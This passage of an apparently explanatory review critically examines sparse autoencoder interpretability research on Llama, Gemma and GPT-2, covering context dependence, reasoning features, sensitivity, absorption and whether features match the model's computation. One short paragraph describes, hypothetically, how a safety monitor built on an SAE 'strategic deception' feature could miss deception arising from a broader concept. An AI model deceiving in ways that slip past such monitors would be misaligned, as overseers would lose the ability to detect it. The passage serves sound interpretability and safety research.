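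Ordinary excerpts are also still the better starting point on average. Descriptions that started from Neuronpedia's excerpts had a final score of 91.4%, compared with 88.5% for those that started from single-token scans. The gap comes from sentences that should have made the feature fire. Descriptions from scans were right on 84.8% of these and descriptions from excerpts on 91.6%, whereas scans did slightly better on near misses. We would expect this if the scans found the right words but sometimes missed the context those words need to make the feature fire.

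### Does the SAE lose context as well?

So far the problem has been in the description. Feature 17/17320 does distinguish coffee from zebras, but its description is vague. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs themselves are also flawed, because their training relies on false assumptions about text.

Their argument starts from the loss, which adds up a reconstruction error and a penalty for each token separately. In Bayesian terms, minimising such a loss amounts to finding the most probable feature activations under a prior, meaning an assumption about which activations are likely before one has looked at the data. Write $\mathbf{z}_t$ for all the feature activations at token $t$ and $R$ for the penalty. The prior is then

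$$P(\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda R(\mathbf{z}_t)\right)$$

Because this is a product of identical factors, it implies that tokens are independent and that about the same number of features should be active at the first token of a document as at the thousandth. Neither assumption suits language. For example, a paragraph that is about coffee at one token is probably still about coffee at the next.

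But a prior only weakly influences which features an SAE learns. If neighbouring tokens have similar activations, an SAE that reconstructs them well will often give them the same features, whatever prior its loss implies. Sun and colleagues found context-binding features, which fire on long stretches of text, in SAEs with this kind of loss. It is therefore more useful to ask how much context is lost in practice.

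Lubana and colleagues describe one way that descriptions could hide a feature's dependence on context. Suppose that activations vary smoothly in several directions at once, for example with a story's progress, its mood and its speaker. If the SAE can use only $K$ features per token and the activations vary in at least $K$ directions, it can reconstruct them well only by dividing the smooth region into pieces and using a different set of features for each. Two nearly identical activations on either side of a boundary then get different sets of features. The context is still represented in some form, but it is spread over many features that each cover a small piece, so no single feature's description would mention the smooth change.

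Layer 18 has one feature for coffee in almost any context and another for drinks. Together, they may record the context quite well, but someone who reads their descriptions one at a time would still get a poor idea of how that information is divided between them.

### How much of an activation comes from earlier text?

To check whether activations really violate these assumptions, Lubana and colleagues ran text from the Pile, a large open collection, through Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their first measurement estimates how many directions the activations occupy at each position in a document. They take activations from many documents at the same position, scale them to equal length, and compute

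$$d_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i(t)^2}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the shares of the activations' total squared length that lie along a set of perpendicular directions. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ directions, the formula gives $k$. The value rises steadily with position. When the researchers shuffled the tokens' activations within each document, it stayed nearly constant.

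Lubana and colleagues take this to mean that later tokens need more features, contrary to the SAE's prior. But the formula measures how much documents differ, which can be high even when each activation contains few features. Suppose that every document has just one active feature at position 500, and that the documents divide evenly among 100 features with perpendicular directions. Each $\lambda_i$ is then 1/100 and the formula gives 100, although every activation contains a single feature. Documents probably diverge as they go on, which would raise the value even if the number of active features per token stayed the same.

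Lubana and colleagues also measured how much of a token's activation they could reconstruct from a weighted sum of the activations of the tokens before it. With 500 earlier tokens, they could account for up to 80% of the variance.

Calling this part "predictable" can mislead, because the calculation uses the current token's activation to choose the best proportions, while a forecast would use only the earlier tokens. The calculation therefore measures how much of the activation lies in directions that earlier activations also occupy. Even random directions would account for some of it. Gemma 2 2B has activations of 2,304 numbers, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of the variance on average.

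The measured 80% is far higher, but some of the difference may not come from this particular document. Activations from any English text share many directions, such as those for common words and grammar. Isolating the effect of context requires comparing the result with how much 500 activations from an unrelated document would explain. The 80% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much of a token's activation depends on the document around it. Even if the true share is much smaller, the activation could still depend substantially on context that short excerpts can't show.

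### An autoencoder with a memory

Lubana and colleagues also built an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into two parts. The first is a weighted average of feature activations from earlier tokens, with weights chosen by an attention mechanism similar to a transformer's. The second comes from an ordinary SAE that reconstructs only what remains. The penalty applies only to the second part, so the method assumes that new information is independent from token to token but allows the context to persist.

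Its reconstructions are no better than those of a good SAE. On web text, both explain 79% of the variance. There, the context part makes up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 17% of the variance by itself, while the part for new information explains 66%. The context part probably includes much that is nearly the same for every token, which adds length but little variation. The ordinary SAE still captures most of what distinguishes one token's activation from another's.

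The context part follows the course of a text better than ordinary SAEs do. The researchers divided the activations in a document into a slowly changing half and a quickly changing half, then measured how similar the features were to each half on a scale from 0 to 1. The context part scored 0.75 on the slow half, while three ordinary SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37. All three scored higher on the fast half, at 0.54. So ordinary SAEs retain some of the slow information, but their features more closely match what changes from word to word.

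In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events, the context part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for two from different events. Ordinary SAE features showed little similarity in either case and tended to group tokens by word. Some of this difference follows from the design, because averages over earlier tokens change slowly. Nearby tokens therefore get similar values whether or not the method has detected an event, and two tokens from the same event are usually closer together than two from different events. Comparing pairs at equal distances would remove the effect of distance.

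Another of their tests uses words that can play more than one role. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "man" for a noun and then have to reread, because it is the verb and "the old" is its subject. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with clearer versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". With ordinary SAE features, the similarity between the subject and the verb changed a lot from one version to the other, and the features grouped the words according to the mistaken reading. The context part kept nearly the same similarities in both versions.

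They interpret the stability as a sign that the context part follows the correct structure, which would mean keeping both readings open until the end of the sentence. That's possible, but a slowly changing average would also be stable across the two versions. And an ordinary SAE isn't necessarily wrong to reflect the mistaken reading. When Gemma processes "man", it hasn't yet reached "the boat", so its activation may well favour the noun, and the features would then reflect that activation accurately.

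The method also has a drawback for anyone who wants descriptions. It puts context in a part with no sparsity penalty, where many units can be active at once, so describing one feature at a time no longer works well there. The researchers apply the usual describing procedure only to the part for new information, which yields familiar features for things like optimism, universities and slang.

The layer may also matter. In layer 26 of Llama, the context part no longer dominated the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that a model discards context that is no longer useful as it gets closer to producing the next token, and that ordinary SAEs may suit these later layers better. The coffee features that Ronge and colleagues tested for context are in layers 17 and 18, near the middle, where the new method worked best.

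### Is the context used where it appears?

Even if 80% of an activation did come from the surrounding document, that would show only that information about the document is present at that token. The model might use that information there to choose the next word, or later, when other tokens attend to this one. It might also not use it at all, because other tokens can get information about coffee by attending directly to the word "coffee".

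The amount of variance doesn't show which of these is true. The direction that Delisle and Tan found in Llama accounted for nearly all of the variance, yet the model predicted just as well when given only the direction's average value at each position. A direction can therefore account for a large share of the variance but carry very little text-specific information that the model needs.

Lubana and colleagues arranged everyday words such as "apple" and "car" as points in a network, with connections unrelated to the words' meanings. They took a random walk through the network and gave Gemma the resulting list of words. After enough steps, Gemma began to predict words that were connected to the current one, which it could only have learned from the list. A two-dimensional projection of its activations also showed the layout of the network.

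The researchers then replaced the last token's position in such a projection with that of another word, and checked whether Gemma's predictions moved to the other word's neighbours. This worked for four of nine words with the context part of their method, but not with the part for new information or with ordinary SAE features. For those four words, the result is evidence that Gemma uses context stored at the current token, and that ordinary SAE features failed to capture it in a usable form. Because the replacement failed for the other five words, the context part is at best an incomplete account of what Gemma uses. Lubana and colleagues say they need more interventions of this kind before they can make claims about mechanism.

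One could run a similar test on 17/17320. In "coffee from Africa", one would remove the information that attention carried from "coffee" into the activation at "Africa", then measure how the next-token predictions change. One would also have to block attention from "Africa" to "coffee" in later layers, so that they don't copy the same information again. If the predictions barely changed, the feature would still accurately indicate that coffee came up earlier, but Llama's choice of the next word would hardly depend on it.

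## Does a feature named after a concept respond to the concept or to particular words?

A feature's description usually names a concept, but the feature may respond only to a particular word, or even to part of one. Ronge and colleagues found three examples in Llama 3.1 8B. Feature 29/30028 is described as "references to coffee" but also fires on "coffin". Feature 18/6893, supposedly about Morocco, fires on "morsel" and "morals". Feature 18/14711 is described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" but also fires strongly on "exposure" in a sentence about a photographer's camera settings.

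Ronge and colleagues conclude that the coffee and Morocco features respond to the tokens "coff" and "mor", so they represent strings of letters and not human concepts. That conclusion may be slightly too quick. If Llama receives "coffin" as "coff" followed by "in", it processes "coff" first. Without helpful context, the word could still be "coffee" at that point, and a coffee feature might fire for that reason. A sentence about a funeral would test this, because the context would make coffee unlikely before "coff" appeared. This explanation doesn't work for the exposure feature, because "exposure" came after "photographer" and "camera", which had already made its meaning clear.

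A better description could fix these cases. For example, the description "the word 'exposure'" fits everything Ronge and colleagues report about feature 18/14711. It's much harder to tell whether a feature responds to a concept or to particular words when the concept is abstract and comes with its own style of writing, as reasoning does.

### Looking for reasoning features

Several research groups have searched for reasoning features by comparing feature activations on step-by-step reasoning with those on other text. But written reasoning also has a typical vocabulary, such as "wait", "let's" and "therefore". A feature that fires only on "wait" would show a difference between the two kinds of text too. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature:

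- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It doesn't fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style or vocabulary without changing the logic.

For reasoning text, they used a set of difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions and a set of general questions with written-out reasoning. Ordinary text came from the Pile. They cut everything into passages of 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

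$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{other}}}{s_i}$$

Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates. They did this in 22 configurations, which differ in the model, the layer, the reasoning text or the ranking measure. Fourteen use Gemma 3 models or a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Six use older models, including Llama 3.1 8B with a Llama Scope SAE, and the last two replace Cohen's $d$ with other measures.

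In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. But many candidates separate reasoning text from ordinary text rather poorly. Ma and colleagues ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 4B directly by how well they distinguish the two. On average, the top 100 activated more strongly on a reasoning passage than on an ordinary one only 67% of the time. So it isn't clear that these candidates meet even the first criterion.

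### Inserting a few tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens in the reasoning text that activated it most strongly. They inserted three of these tokens into ordinary passages, either at the start, spread throughout, or in place of other words. In other versions of the test, they inserted short phrases, or tokens along with words that often precede them. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's $d$, and kept the largest effect from any version. They counted a candidate as at least partly driven by tokens if its $d$ was 0.2 or more.

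Between 45% and 90% of candidates reached a $d$ of 0.2 in the main configurations. Chance can explain little of this, because the random error in $d$ is only about 0.06 with groups of this size. But 0.2 is a small effect, and a feature can reach it while also responding to other things. Only 23% to 66% of candidates reached 0.8, which counts as a large effect. In Gemma 2 2B, 1% or 2% reached 0.8, depending on the reasoning text.

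Ma and colleagues also compared activation sizes at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. Inserting tokens raised the average from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 measured on reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text. A few features with very large activations probably account for most of the match in the averages.

### Counterexamples for the remaining features

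Some candidates barely responded to the inserted tokens. For up to 20 of these in each configuration, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern the feature responds to and then try to separate that pattern from reasoning. Gemini wrote new passages that contained the pattern but supposedly no reasoning, and a passage counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half of the feature's highest value on the original reasoning samples. Gemini also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most strongly, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation was below 5% of that highest value. Gemini had ten rounds to find three of each, and then gave a verdict on the feature.

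None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 126 tested in the others. Feature 1123 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B failed in a typical way. It fires on first-person text with words like "effectively" and "thoroughly" alongside "first" and "next". One of the original passages was a calculation of how many stickers Jane has left after giving away 4 of her 7. The feature didn't fire on a paraphrase with the same subtraction but no first-person phrasing, but it did fire on a passage about someone stocking a break room with coffee beans.

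Some of the counterexamples are less convincing. Feature 163 fired on a passage about tourists needing to cross a jungle and then a river to reach temple ruins. Ma and colleagues count this as non-reasoning, but working out the steps to a goal is arguably a kind of reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also describe the reasoning instead of carrying it out, so a feature that tracks the process of reasoning should stay inactive on them.

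The criteria are also very strict: a single feature must fire on all reasoning, however it is worded, and on no imitation of it, while a capable model searches for exceptions. Many useful features would probably fail a comparable test. The coffee feature 18/9463 did not fire on "ristretto" or "crema", so it might well not fire on a paraphrase built from such terms, yet its description is still a good guide to when it fires. Running the same test on features like this one would show how much weight to give a failure.

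Ma and colleagues picked candidates by ranking features on the difference between reasoning text and ordinary web text. The two kinds of text differ in style and subject, so this ranking will favour features that follow them. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for the mathematics problems were also in the top 100 for the general questions. A feature for reasoning in general ought to appear in both lists, but features for style could easily push it out of either one.

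The study is therefore strong evidence that being more active on reasoning text isn't enough to make a feature a reasoning feature. It doesn't show that the models don't reason, or that their SAEs contain no information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond to both wording and reasoning, or that information about reasoning could be spread over many features.

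### Why sparsity might favour recurring words

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about how this problem could arise. They write an activation from reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $\mathbf{g}$ contains everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread evenly over $m$ further directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The numbers $a$ and $b$ set the sizes of the two parts.

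They then assume an ideal SAE whose decoder has these directions, which are perpendicular. It only has to choose the feature activations that minimise the standard SAE loss, with $\lambda$ as the weight of the penalty on activation. Because the directions are perpendicular, we can solve for each activation separately. The best activation is the true value moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or zero if the true value is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The cue lies in one direction, so it loses $\lambda/2$ only once. The varied part has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{m}$ in each of its directions, so if $m$ is large, nearly all of these values fall below $\lambda/2$ and are set to zero.

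The theorem puts an upper limit on the share of the varied part's squared length that survives:

$$\text{share kept} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

Here $u$ is the threshold $\lambda/2$ divided by the typical size in each direction. Suppose $\lambda/b = 0.5$, so the threshold is $0.25b$. The last column below uses the exact expression from their proof, which they simplify to get the limit.

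| Directions ($m$) | Typical size in each | $u$ | Upper limit on share kept | Exact share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.25b$ | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | $0.125b$ | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | $0.083b$ | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue of size $b$ would shrink to $0.75b$ and keep 56% of its squared length in all three cases. So two parts of equal overall size can keep very different shares of their squared length, depending only on how many directions each occupies.

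The mathematics is sound, but its interpretation depends on what each part of the theorem's model represents. The model has only one direction that all reasoning shares, and Ma and colleagues label it a cue. If reasoning had a stable direction, the same calculation would predict that the SAE keeps it just as well. The theorem therefore shows that the SAE preferentially keeps whatever recurs in a fixed direction over whatever varies across many. It can't show that words recur in this way and reasoning doesn't.

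The theorem also assumes that the variation follows a normal distribution and is equally large in every direction. Real reasoning may involve a limited set of common steps, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases. If each step had its own direction and only a few occurred at once, an SAE could learn a feature for each. The theorem leaves out SAE training and allows negative activations, which real SAEs don't. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, and it seems right to treat it as no more than that.

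For TopK SAEs like those in Llama Scope, they prove a different limit. The share kept is at most

$$\frac{K}{m}\left(2\ln(2m) + 2\right)$$

With $K = 50$, this limit falls below 100% only when the variation covers more than about 840 directions. The limit is loose, so a TopK SAE could still lose much of the variation with fewer directions, but the theorem doesn't prove that it would.

### Features that stay inactive on text that fits

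A feature can also fail to fire on text that fits its description. Ronge and colleagues tested feature 27/1729, described as "words related to coffee", on a list of coffee terms, and it fired only on "frappuccino" and "arabica". Excerpts on which a feature fires can't reveal such failures, because they don't include the text it missed.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts on which a feature fires and asked it to write ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. The test doesn't use a description of the feature, so a bad description can't be the reason the feature stays inactive.

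Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They kept only the 2,061 that fired often enough to supply 15 excerpts and still fired on at least 90% of those excerpts after they were shortened. Most of these features had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (about 2%) with 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues describe this as "many" interpretable features with poor sensitivity, but it is a small share.

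Even the 6% may be a little high, because each score is based on only ten texts. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would fire on five or fewer of the ten about 3% of the time. Chance of this kind is very unlikely to explain the 23 lowest scores. But the filter removed features that depend on longer context or rarely fire, and those might have done worse.

Poor sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. Human judges checked this by comparing texts with a feature's real excerpts, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. This rules out bad writing as the main cause, but some features may follow a narrower pattern that people don't notice,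 in which case not firing would be correct.

Sensitivity falls as SAEs get larger. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven types of smaller SAEs. Adding features can therefore make descriptions more specific and improve reconstruction, but make the features fire less reliably.

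### Absorption

One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It can occur when one feature represents a general concept, such as mathematics, and another represents a special case, such as algebra. Tian and colleagues explain that the pressure for sparsity can stop the mathematics feature from firing on algebra, because the algebra feature fires there instead.

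A small calculation shows why. Let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ be perpendicular directions of length one, for mathematics and for what is specific to algebra. An algebra token then has the activation $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$. If the SAE uses one feature for each direction, both have an activation of 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. Now suppose that the algebra feature's decoder direction is

$$\frac{\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

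This feature can reconstruct the token by itself with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is equally good. The mathematics feature has to stay inactive, because otherwise the reconstruction would contain too much of $\mathbf{p}$. Absorption has a similar advantage in a TopK SAE, where it uses one of the $K$ features allowed to be active instead of two.

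Someone who used the mathematics feature to find mathematical text would miss the algebra, even though the feature's excerpts would all be about mathematics and "mathematics" would look like an excellent description. Absorption might also explain part of the decline in sensitivity, because larger SAEs have room for more special cases, though Tian and colleagues didn't isolate its contribution.

Llama's coffee features show how hard it is to recognise absorption from descriptions alone. Five features in layer 18 have descriptions that mention coffee. Ronge and colleagues tested all five on terms chosen to suit each description, and only two responded more strongly to their own terms than the other four did. Guessing would give one on average. Absorption could explain this result, but so could a subject split among overlapping features, or vague descriptions. Identifying absorption would require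 checking whether a general feature is inactive exactly where a more specific one fires.

### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found another cause in TopK SAEs, where a feature fires only if it ranks among the $K$ strongest. They took features that fire on a text and measured how many still fire on a paraphrase, mostly using layer 8 of GPT-2. Common features, which fire at least half of the time, nearly always still fired. Rare features, which fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time, still fired in 65.0% of cases in an SAE with 3,072 features and $K = 32$, and in 58.5% of cases in one with 12,288 features and $K = 128$.

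To separate the effects of size and $K$, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three sizes and three values of $K$. Raising $K$ from 32 to 128 lowered the rare features' average survival from 64.5% to 49.7%, while their average survival at each of the three sizes stayed between 57.0% and 58.9%. They conclude that the increase in $K$ causes the decline. But the effect may be weaker in the largest SAEs, where survival at $K = 128$ was 58.5%, slightly above the average for that size over all three values of $K$.

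Their explanation is that a larger $K$ puts the cutoff among features with nearly equal scores, where a small change can reorder them. In one example, a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved a feature from 128th, just inside the cutoff, to 155th. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Features near any threshold should cross it more often, so these rates support the explanation but don't show that the lost features mattered.

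Tian and colleagues found the opposite tendency. SAEs with more features active at once had higher average sensitivity, even after accounting for how often features fire, so the focus on rare features probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A difference in measurement might explain it. Huang and colleagues applied the SAE to the average activation of all the tokens in a text, although it had learned to reconstruct single tokens. An average mixes many words together, and the features active on it may be much closer in strength than those active on a single token.

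Paraphrasing also changes the words, and some features may correctly track a word rather than a concept. A feature for the word "exposure" should go inactive when a paraphrase replaces "exposure to chemicals" with "contact with chemicals". If it is described as "exposure to hazards", it will seem to fire wrongly on text about photography and to miss some hazards, even though it consistently tracks the word. Huang and colleagues accept that the function of some rare features may be to encode wording, and leave open whether the features that drop out under paraphrasing represent concepts that people would recognise.

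They also changed the training to keep a text's features above the cutoff on its paraphrases. On GPT-2, this raised the survival rate of rare features on new texts from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. On Gemma 2 9B, the rate went from 64.7% to 63.9%, which is no clear difference.

### Do better descriptions close the gap?

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, argue that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings. They test each description on sentences that do not activate the feature but closely resemble sentences that do. They also break each description into components and refine it step by step, branching into alternatives, and report that this improves the descriptions.

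Close counterexamples should help with describing a feature like 29/30028. If the feature responds to the letters "coff", sentences about espresso that don't contain those letters would show that "references to coffee" is too broad. They wouldn't show that the feature also fires on "coffin", because counterexamples include only text where it doesn't fire. The describing model would have to see an excerpt containing "coffin" or think of the word itself.

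An agent that chooses its own tests could do that. Parkhamchuk and Payne built one for Gemma 2 2B, after first estimating how often ordinary descriptions fail. They checked descriptions of the first 50 features of an SAE by hand, using Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the standard procedure, to generate the descriptions. They judged that 19 failed, or 38%, with a margin of error from about 26% to 52%. Only two of the 19 were factually wrong. Seven were too narrow or too broad, seven left out that the feature is mainly about the model's output, and three were unclear or too long.

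The agent could look at weak as well as strong firings, write sentences to test a hypothesis, steer the model and revise its description. It corrected some of Delphi's mistakes, such as attributing a feature for television-related nouns to the word "on". But on the 27 features that Parkhamchuk and Payne scored, it averaged 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. Human experts, who also had tools for testing and steering, scored 67.6%.

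Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the features limit the scores, because many have no clean meaning to describe. That may be part of it, but the experts' low scores are at least as much evidence of a problem with the scoring. One feature fires on "so" in "so far", "thus" in "thus far" and "to" in "to date". The experts' description covered all three cases and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Another expert description scored worse than guessing, even though it had held up in manual tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, did the scoring and may have applied detailed descriptions poorly.

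The agent also worked to raise the scores, once spending 45 attempts rephrasing a description to gain 2% without investigating the feature any further. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several ways of describing a feature and keeping the highest-scoring result. Better tools can therefore produce better descriptions, but the scores aren't a reliable way to identify them.

Scores based on input text are least suitable for features that mainly concern what the model will write next. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are of this kind. The experts described one as anticipating a next token related to applications. Their description scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%. The agent could have found such effects on the output by steering, but it seldom tried because describing them would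 not have raised its score.

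## What would make a feature part of the model's computation?

A description of a feature can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the feature in its computation, so critics of SAEs distinguish features of the activations from features of the model.

Features of the model are the parts that its computation works with. A graph of the whole model can make this definition exact. Each feature is a node, and an arrow runs from one feature to another if the model uses the first to compute the second. The features of the model are those that make this graph simplest, with the fewest arrows and with separate clusters for separate jobs. Features of the activations, by contrast, are the parts that best summarise a single layer's activations. One way to define them exactly is as the set of parts that describes those activations in the fewest bits.

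SAEs are trained only to summarize one layer's activations well, which doesn't guarantee that the two definitions pick out the same features. Anyone who treats an SAE as a record of the model's reasoning assumes that they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a network's parameters and nonlinearities carry out the computation, while activations are only what they operate on. Identifying a mechanism from SAE features takes further analysis, which is laborious and can depend on the choice of text.

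The definition of model features is more useful for describing a good explanation than for testing any particular feature, because nobody can search through every possible graph of a large model, and two very different graphs might be equally simple. The critics argue from four small examples in which we know what the network computes.

### Structure that the model ignores

Suppose a small network adds two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In all the available data, the pairs lie on a complicated curve, but the network doesn't use this fact. Its activations still lie on a curve, because they are transformed inputs. An SAE would learn features for different stretches of this curve, and a researcher might well find them meaningful. Yet if we gave the network a pair off the curve, it would still add them.

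Text contains far more structure than any model can learn, so some SAE features could reflect structure the model hasn't learned. Heimersheim, in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, imagines a language model whose training text left out Wikipedia. An SAE trained on text that includes Wikipedia would probably learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax, which Heimersheim wouldn't count as a feature of the model. He objects to features that exist only because a concept is common in the SAE's text, though he doesn't mind if an SAE misses a concept because its text lacked it. Training the SAE on the model's own training text wouldn't fully solve this, since the model doesn't necessarily use every concept that is common in that text.

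In another of his hypothetical cases, an SAE trained on a model playing the board game Risk and the computer game Civilization might learn a feature for strategic deception when the model uses a broader concept, such as power dynamics. A safety monitor built on the deception feature would then miss deception that arises from the broader concept in other settings.

The way models are trained partly answers the general worry. Next-token training rewards a model for learning any correlation that improves its predictions, so the model has probably learned much of the structure that an SAE would find. The Wikipedia example is also weaker than it looks, because a model that never saw Wikipedia has still seen footnotes, markup and other encyclopedias, and the new feature could be a combination of things it does use. But both points are about what is likely across many features, and they don't show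 whether a particular feature is part of the model's computation.

### A curve cut into pieces

Even when the model uses some structure, an SAE may divide it up differently than the model does. Suppose that some quantity traces a curve through ten dimensions of a layer's activations. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 features, each for a short segment. The model might instead use 100 directions, which cover most of the curve more coarsely but a few crucial segments more finely. Most of the 500 features would then match no direction the model uses. GPT-2 has a similar curve, which encodes each token's position, and an SAE on the input to the first layer learns a set of features for segments of it.

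*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) illustrates the problem with a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features each divide it into arcs, with every feature responsible for one arc. If the directions are evenly spaced and exactly one of the $n$ features fires at a time, the average squared error, as a share of the circle's squared radius, is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

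This comes to 18% with 4 features, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24. More features always give a better reconstruction, so the number of pieces depends on how many features are available to the SAE, not on how finely the model distinguishes points on the circle. The paper also warns that an SAE may keep dividing a curve instead of learning rarer features.

### Colour and shape

Suppose a layer represents four objects: a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's features are red, blue, square and circle. Their directions, $\mathbf{r}$, $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{c}$, have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The activation for a red square is then $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{s}$.

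An SAE with four features can reconstruct all four objects perfectly in two ways. It can have one feature for each colour and one for each shape, or it can have one for each whole object. In the second case, the decoder direction for a red square is $(\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$.

| | Separate features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the SAE | red, blue, square, circle | red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle |
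| Active features per object | 2 | 1 |
| Activations for a red square | 1 and 1 | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Sparsity penalty per object | $2\lambda$ | about $1.41\lambda$ |

The combined features have a lower loss, so training favours them, although the model computes with colour and shape separately. The arithmetic is the same as for absorption, and combined features have the same advantage in a TopK SAE. A smaller $\lambda$ narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. More data from this layer wouldn't show which set of features the model uses, because both sets reconstruct the same four activations.

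The example is a special case because, with two colours and two shapes, both options need four features. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, separate features need 40 units and combined features need 400, which may be more than a small SAE has. Sparsity can also favour separate features when several are active at once. For example, if three features are active in each of two groups of nine, separate features give six active units. Combined features give nine if each one fires whenever both of its parts are present.

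The critics accept this and say they never claimed that SAEs find only combined features. They argue that the sparser set of features needn't be the one the model uses. A model could also compute with "red square" as a single feature while an SAE splits it into colour and shape.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes an experiment meant to show the effect, using artificial data made from sets of features that occur together. A commenter on the post showed that the features the author had called true weren't the natural directions of the first dataset, and the author agreed. When no later computation uses the data, features count as "true" only because the experimenter had them in mind.

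### When does sparsity recover the right parts?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about sparsity. They assume that a model builds its representations from "atomic" features, with at most $K$ active on any input. They then prove that SAEs of increasing size, with a suitable sparsity, recover more and more of the most common atomic features.

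They give the example of someone who looks out of the window every day at a tree beside a sidewalk. At first, a single word for both, "sidewalktree", would save effort. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than using separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree". The incentive to use separate words therefore depends on trees and sidewalks sometimes occurring apart.

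Their theorem requires this of every pair of features, and it also requires the strengths of active features to vary in every combination. The four coloured objects meet the first requirement, since red occurs without square, but not the second, because every strength is exactly 1. If the strengths of red and square varied independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the combined direction would lose an eighth of the squared length on average, while two separate features would still reconstruct everything. So the colour-and-shape example depends partly on its properties being either fully present or absent.

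When two atoms are strongly correlated, a small SAE may blend them into what Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call a molecule. One feature in an SAE with 4,096 features fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In an SAE with 131,072 features, these meanings have largely separate features. They also tracked a feature for words starting with "a". Its accuracy fell as the SAE grew and later recovered, but the dip disappeared when they allowed more active features in the smaller SAEs. This suggests that at least some of the unwanted combinations come from limiting active features too tightly, and that researchers can fix those by loosening the limit.

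This is better evidence for stable features of the activations than for features of the model. The theory assumes that atoms exist and defines them by how sparsely they describe the representation, without reference to later computation. The experiments also used embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. That vector is the model's final output, so no later layers could use the features.

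### By-products of a calculation

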